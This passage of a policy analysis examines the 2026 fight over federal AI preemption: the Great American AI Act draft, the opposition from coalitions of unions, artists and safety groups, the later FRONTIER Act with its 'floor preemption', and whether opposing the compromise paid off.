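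Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a longer letter, is harder to fit into his account. Its more than 130 signers include large unions such as SEIU and AFSCME, the Writers Guild of America West, songwriters, voice actors and child-safety groups. They accepted that the draft's audits and its enforcement powers for state attorneys general were "legitimate proposals" but refused to accept preemption in exchange. They also wanted more on product safety than the sponsors were offering, complaining that the draft wouldn't require any company to make its product safe or keep a dangerous product off the market.

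The letter's main argument was about the line between developing and deploying AI. Trahan and Obernolte meant to leave states free to regulate how people used it. But if a state bars chatbots from helping anyone build a biological weapon, a developer may have to train its model differently to comply, and could then claim that the state was regulating development. The developer wouldn't have to win in court, because an attorney general with a small budget might drop the case to avoid years of litigation. The same argument would apply to rules on deepfakes or discriminatory lending, so groups with very different concerns could all sign the letter.

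Artists had a more specific objection. According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Artists such as Ortiz had been asking since 2023 for the right to inspect that data. The draft would have given safety advocates federal audits but taken away a law that helped artists, so artists had no reason of their own to accept the exchange.

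### Whether allies stopped safety groups from accepting

The draft was a real but provisional offer. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the draft's sponsors as saying that it "isn't a final product." There is much less evidence that safety groups wanted to accept the offer and refused for their allies' sake.

Bullock judged the draft by its effect on serious risks to national security and public safety. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI introduced so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He argued that a state agency in Illinois can't run a complicated auditing program for out-of-state companies, whereas federal officials could license auditors, prevent conflicts of interest and set minimum standards. But the draft was unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions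 inadequate, and it gave whistleblowers little protection beyond what California law already offered. In his view, the draft's benefits didn't justify such a broad preemption clause. Because his objections came from a focus on catastrophic risk, ARI could have opposed the draft for the same reasons without union influence.

Bullock also disagreed with Leicht about what the opponents would accept. He thought the great majority of safety advocates would support or tolerate "one-to-one preemption," in which federal rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports replaced only state laws on the same subjects. He expected the same of child-safety advocates but didn't make that prediction about unions. If he was right, both groups of advocates objected to the draft's particular terms and not to every possible exchange.

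The Alliance for Secure AI comes closest to the case Leicht had in mind. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he opposed its preemption clause and argued that states had done more than the draft to protect children and consumers. His group then signed the Demand Progress letter alongside the unions. A safety group rejected safety provisions it liked, partly to preserve laws on other subjects. Steinhauser may care about those laws himself, and he has never said that he would have accepted the draft if his allies had let him.

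Other safety groups were also building ties with labor. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute added its name to a letter on workers' rights that labor groups had already delivered to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). An organization that asks unions for help with superintelligence presumably hesitates to endorse a bill those unions hate. Such influence leaves hardly any trace, so the public record can't rule it out.

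The draft's poor prospects also had other causes. Bullock notes that its sponsors were fairly junior and didn't appear to have their party leaders' backing. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly divided between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. Industry groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Leicht himself thinks it was almost certainly never going to pass.

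He worries more about the next member of Congress, who might care deeply about frontier safety but disagree with unions about copyright or with privacy groups about data. After seeing how ARI treated Trahan, that member might decide not to propose a compromise at all. Attacking people who offer half of what one wants does carry that risk, though Trahan responded by rewriting her bill.

### Why blocking is easier than agreeing

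A coalition can defeat a bill even if its members object to it for different reasons. To pass one, they need a text that each of them prefers to current law. Adding a member usually makes the coalition stronger, but it can only reduce the number of texts that everyone will accept.

Suppose each member of a coalition has a 60 percent chance of accepting a given compromise and decides independently. Two members would both accept it 36 percent of the time, but five would all accept it only about 8 percent of the time. Real allies' decisions are less independent, and a coalition can sometimes act without a reluctant member. But the moratorium had far more than five opponents, and they ranged from the AFL-CIO to Republican governors.

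Whether members agreed also depended on the bill. The moratorium threatened every member's laws, so members had no reason to disagree about it. But under the June draft, a safety group could gain audits of frontier models while songwriters lost the law on training data and got nothing in return. The coalition could have asked for compensation for them, such as federal rules on training data, but each addition would have given AI companies and Republicans another reason to oppose the bill.

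A coalition's need to protect its reputation makes compromise even harder. Union leaders who have told members that preemption is a gift to billionaires can't easily tell them a few months later that one version is acceptable. Safety groups that used the same language, as ARI did, have the same problem.

Leicht proposes having more safety organizations with different allies. One might work with unions, another with national security conservatives, and a third with pro-technology Democrats. If Congress offered audits in exchange for preemption, at least one would be free to support the deal. He accepts that they would sometimes fight each other in public, but prefers that to a united position on policies nobody is sure about. But a legislator who wants a weak law could then choose whichever safety group asks for least and ignore the rest.

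Allies can also avoid conflict when the group that benefits from a deal is the one that makes the concessions. Safety advocates can give up state frontier laws in return for better federal ones without asking songwriters or nurses to give up anything. The bill that followed the June draft came much closer to that kind of exchange.

### The bill that followed

Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from it, with a narrower preemption clause. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws. This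 is close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock had recommended earlier that month.

The safety provisions survived, and in one respect the new bill was much stronger than the draft Bullock had described. If the secretary of commerce found that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could suspend its development, deployment or internal use, even if the company had no plans to release it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. Auditors who thought a model posed such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

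The bill also had a weak test for catastrophic risk. Auditors of the very largest developers would judge whether precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk. A company that promises to cure cancer could use this test to defend a very large risk. Nothing in the summary indicates that unions or artists asked for the test, which looks more like a concession to AI developers.

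Labor lost more than safety advocates did between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act. The Act, which deals only with frontier developers, kept the catastrophic-risk provisions but dropped the draft's money for worker training and AI literacy. People who fear dilution would expect the opposite. The union leaders may not have minded, since they had wanted neither the draft nor its preemption clause.

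The bill moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Democrats won the House in November, and on November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption," which would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. The Demand Progress letter had asked for "a strong federal floor" in June, so the allies had agreed on at least this part of a bill, despite claims that they couldn't agree on one.

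The floor was easy to agree on because none of the allies would lose anything by it. But it would deny the AI companies the single national standard they wanted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a floor would leave the industry with the same patchwork of state laws it has now. Very probably it would, so the companies would have little reason to help the bill through Congress. It would also be hard to decide which laws count as "more protective." For example, a state might require more frequent audits than the federal government but let companies keep the results secret.

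### Whether waiting paid off

Supporters of ARI's strategy can point out that the terms improved twice in less than six months. The June draft would have overridden any state law aimed at AI development, the July bill only new rules in three areas, and the November version would leave any stronger state law in place. Safety groups would have gotten much less by accepting the June draft.

But opposition and elections both contributed to these changes. The July changes came soon after unions, state legislators and safety lawyers complained, and Trahan's office had already signaled that it was open to fixing some of the problems Bullock raised. The complaints probably helped, though nobody has shown which ones mattered. The November change came two weeks after the midterms, which greatly reduced Trahan's need for Republican votes in the House. ARI had bet that the political situation would improve,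 and it did, but not all of the improvement was due to the alliance.

The improved bill has also not become law. As of November 29, 2026, Trahan had not released the full text of the revision, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced. It would then need some Republican votes in the Senate and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard," which is hard to reconcile with letting every state add stricter rules.

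Suppose, with invented numbers, that the June draft was worth half as much to safety advocates as a law with a federal floor, and that their full support would have given it a 5 percent chance of passing. Supporting it was then worth 2.5 percent as much as the stronger law (0.05 × 0.5). If waiting did no harm, opposing the draft was better as long as that raised the chance of the stronger law by more than 2.5 percentage points. If a year's delay reduced the stronger law's value by a fifth, opposition would have had to raise the chance by a little over 3 points. Leicht's view that the draft would have failed anyway therefore weakens his case against ARI's decision, but it doesn't affect his worry about discouraging future compromises.

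Delay is worse for people who expect very powerful AI in 2027, and they might reasonably prefer weak audits now to strong ones after it arrives. Waiting also gives the administration time to get preemption without making concessions. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If the courts disagree with EPIC, AI companies will have less reason to accept audits in exchange for a preemption law they no longer need.

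A strategy of waiting for Congress depends on states that pass strong AI laws, and those laws can weaken in the meantime. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notices to the public, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the original. But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite industry requests for a veto, and Illinois went further than California by requiring audits of frontier developers.

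Safety advocates had no such bargain to consider in 2023. No state had passed a frontier safety law, so they would have lost little existing law to preemption, and the industry had less reason to offer anything in exchange for it. An alliance formed that year could probably have kept a simple promise to oppose bad bills together. That promise would have been harder to keep in 2026, when Congress offered some of the allies something worth having.
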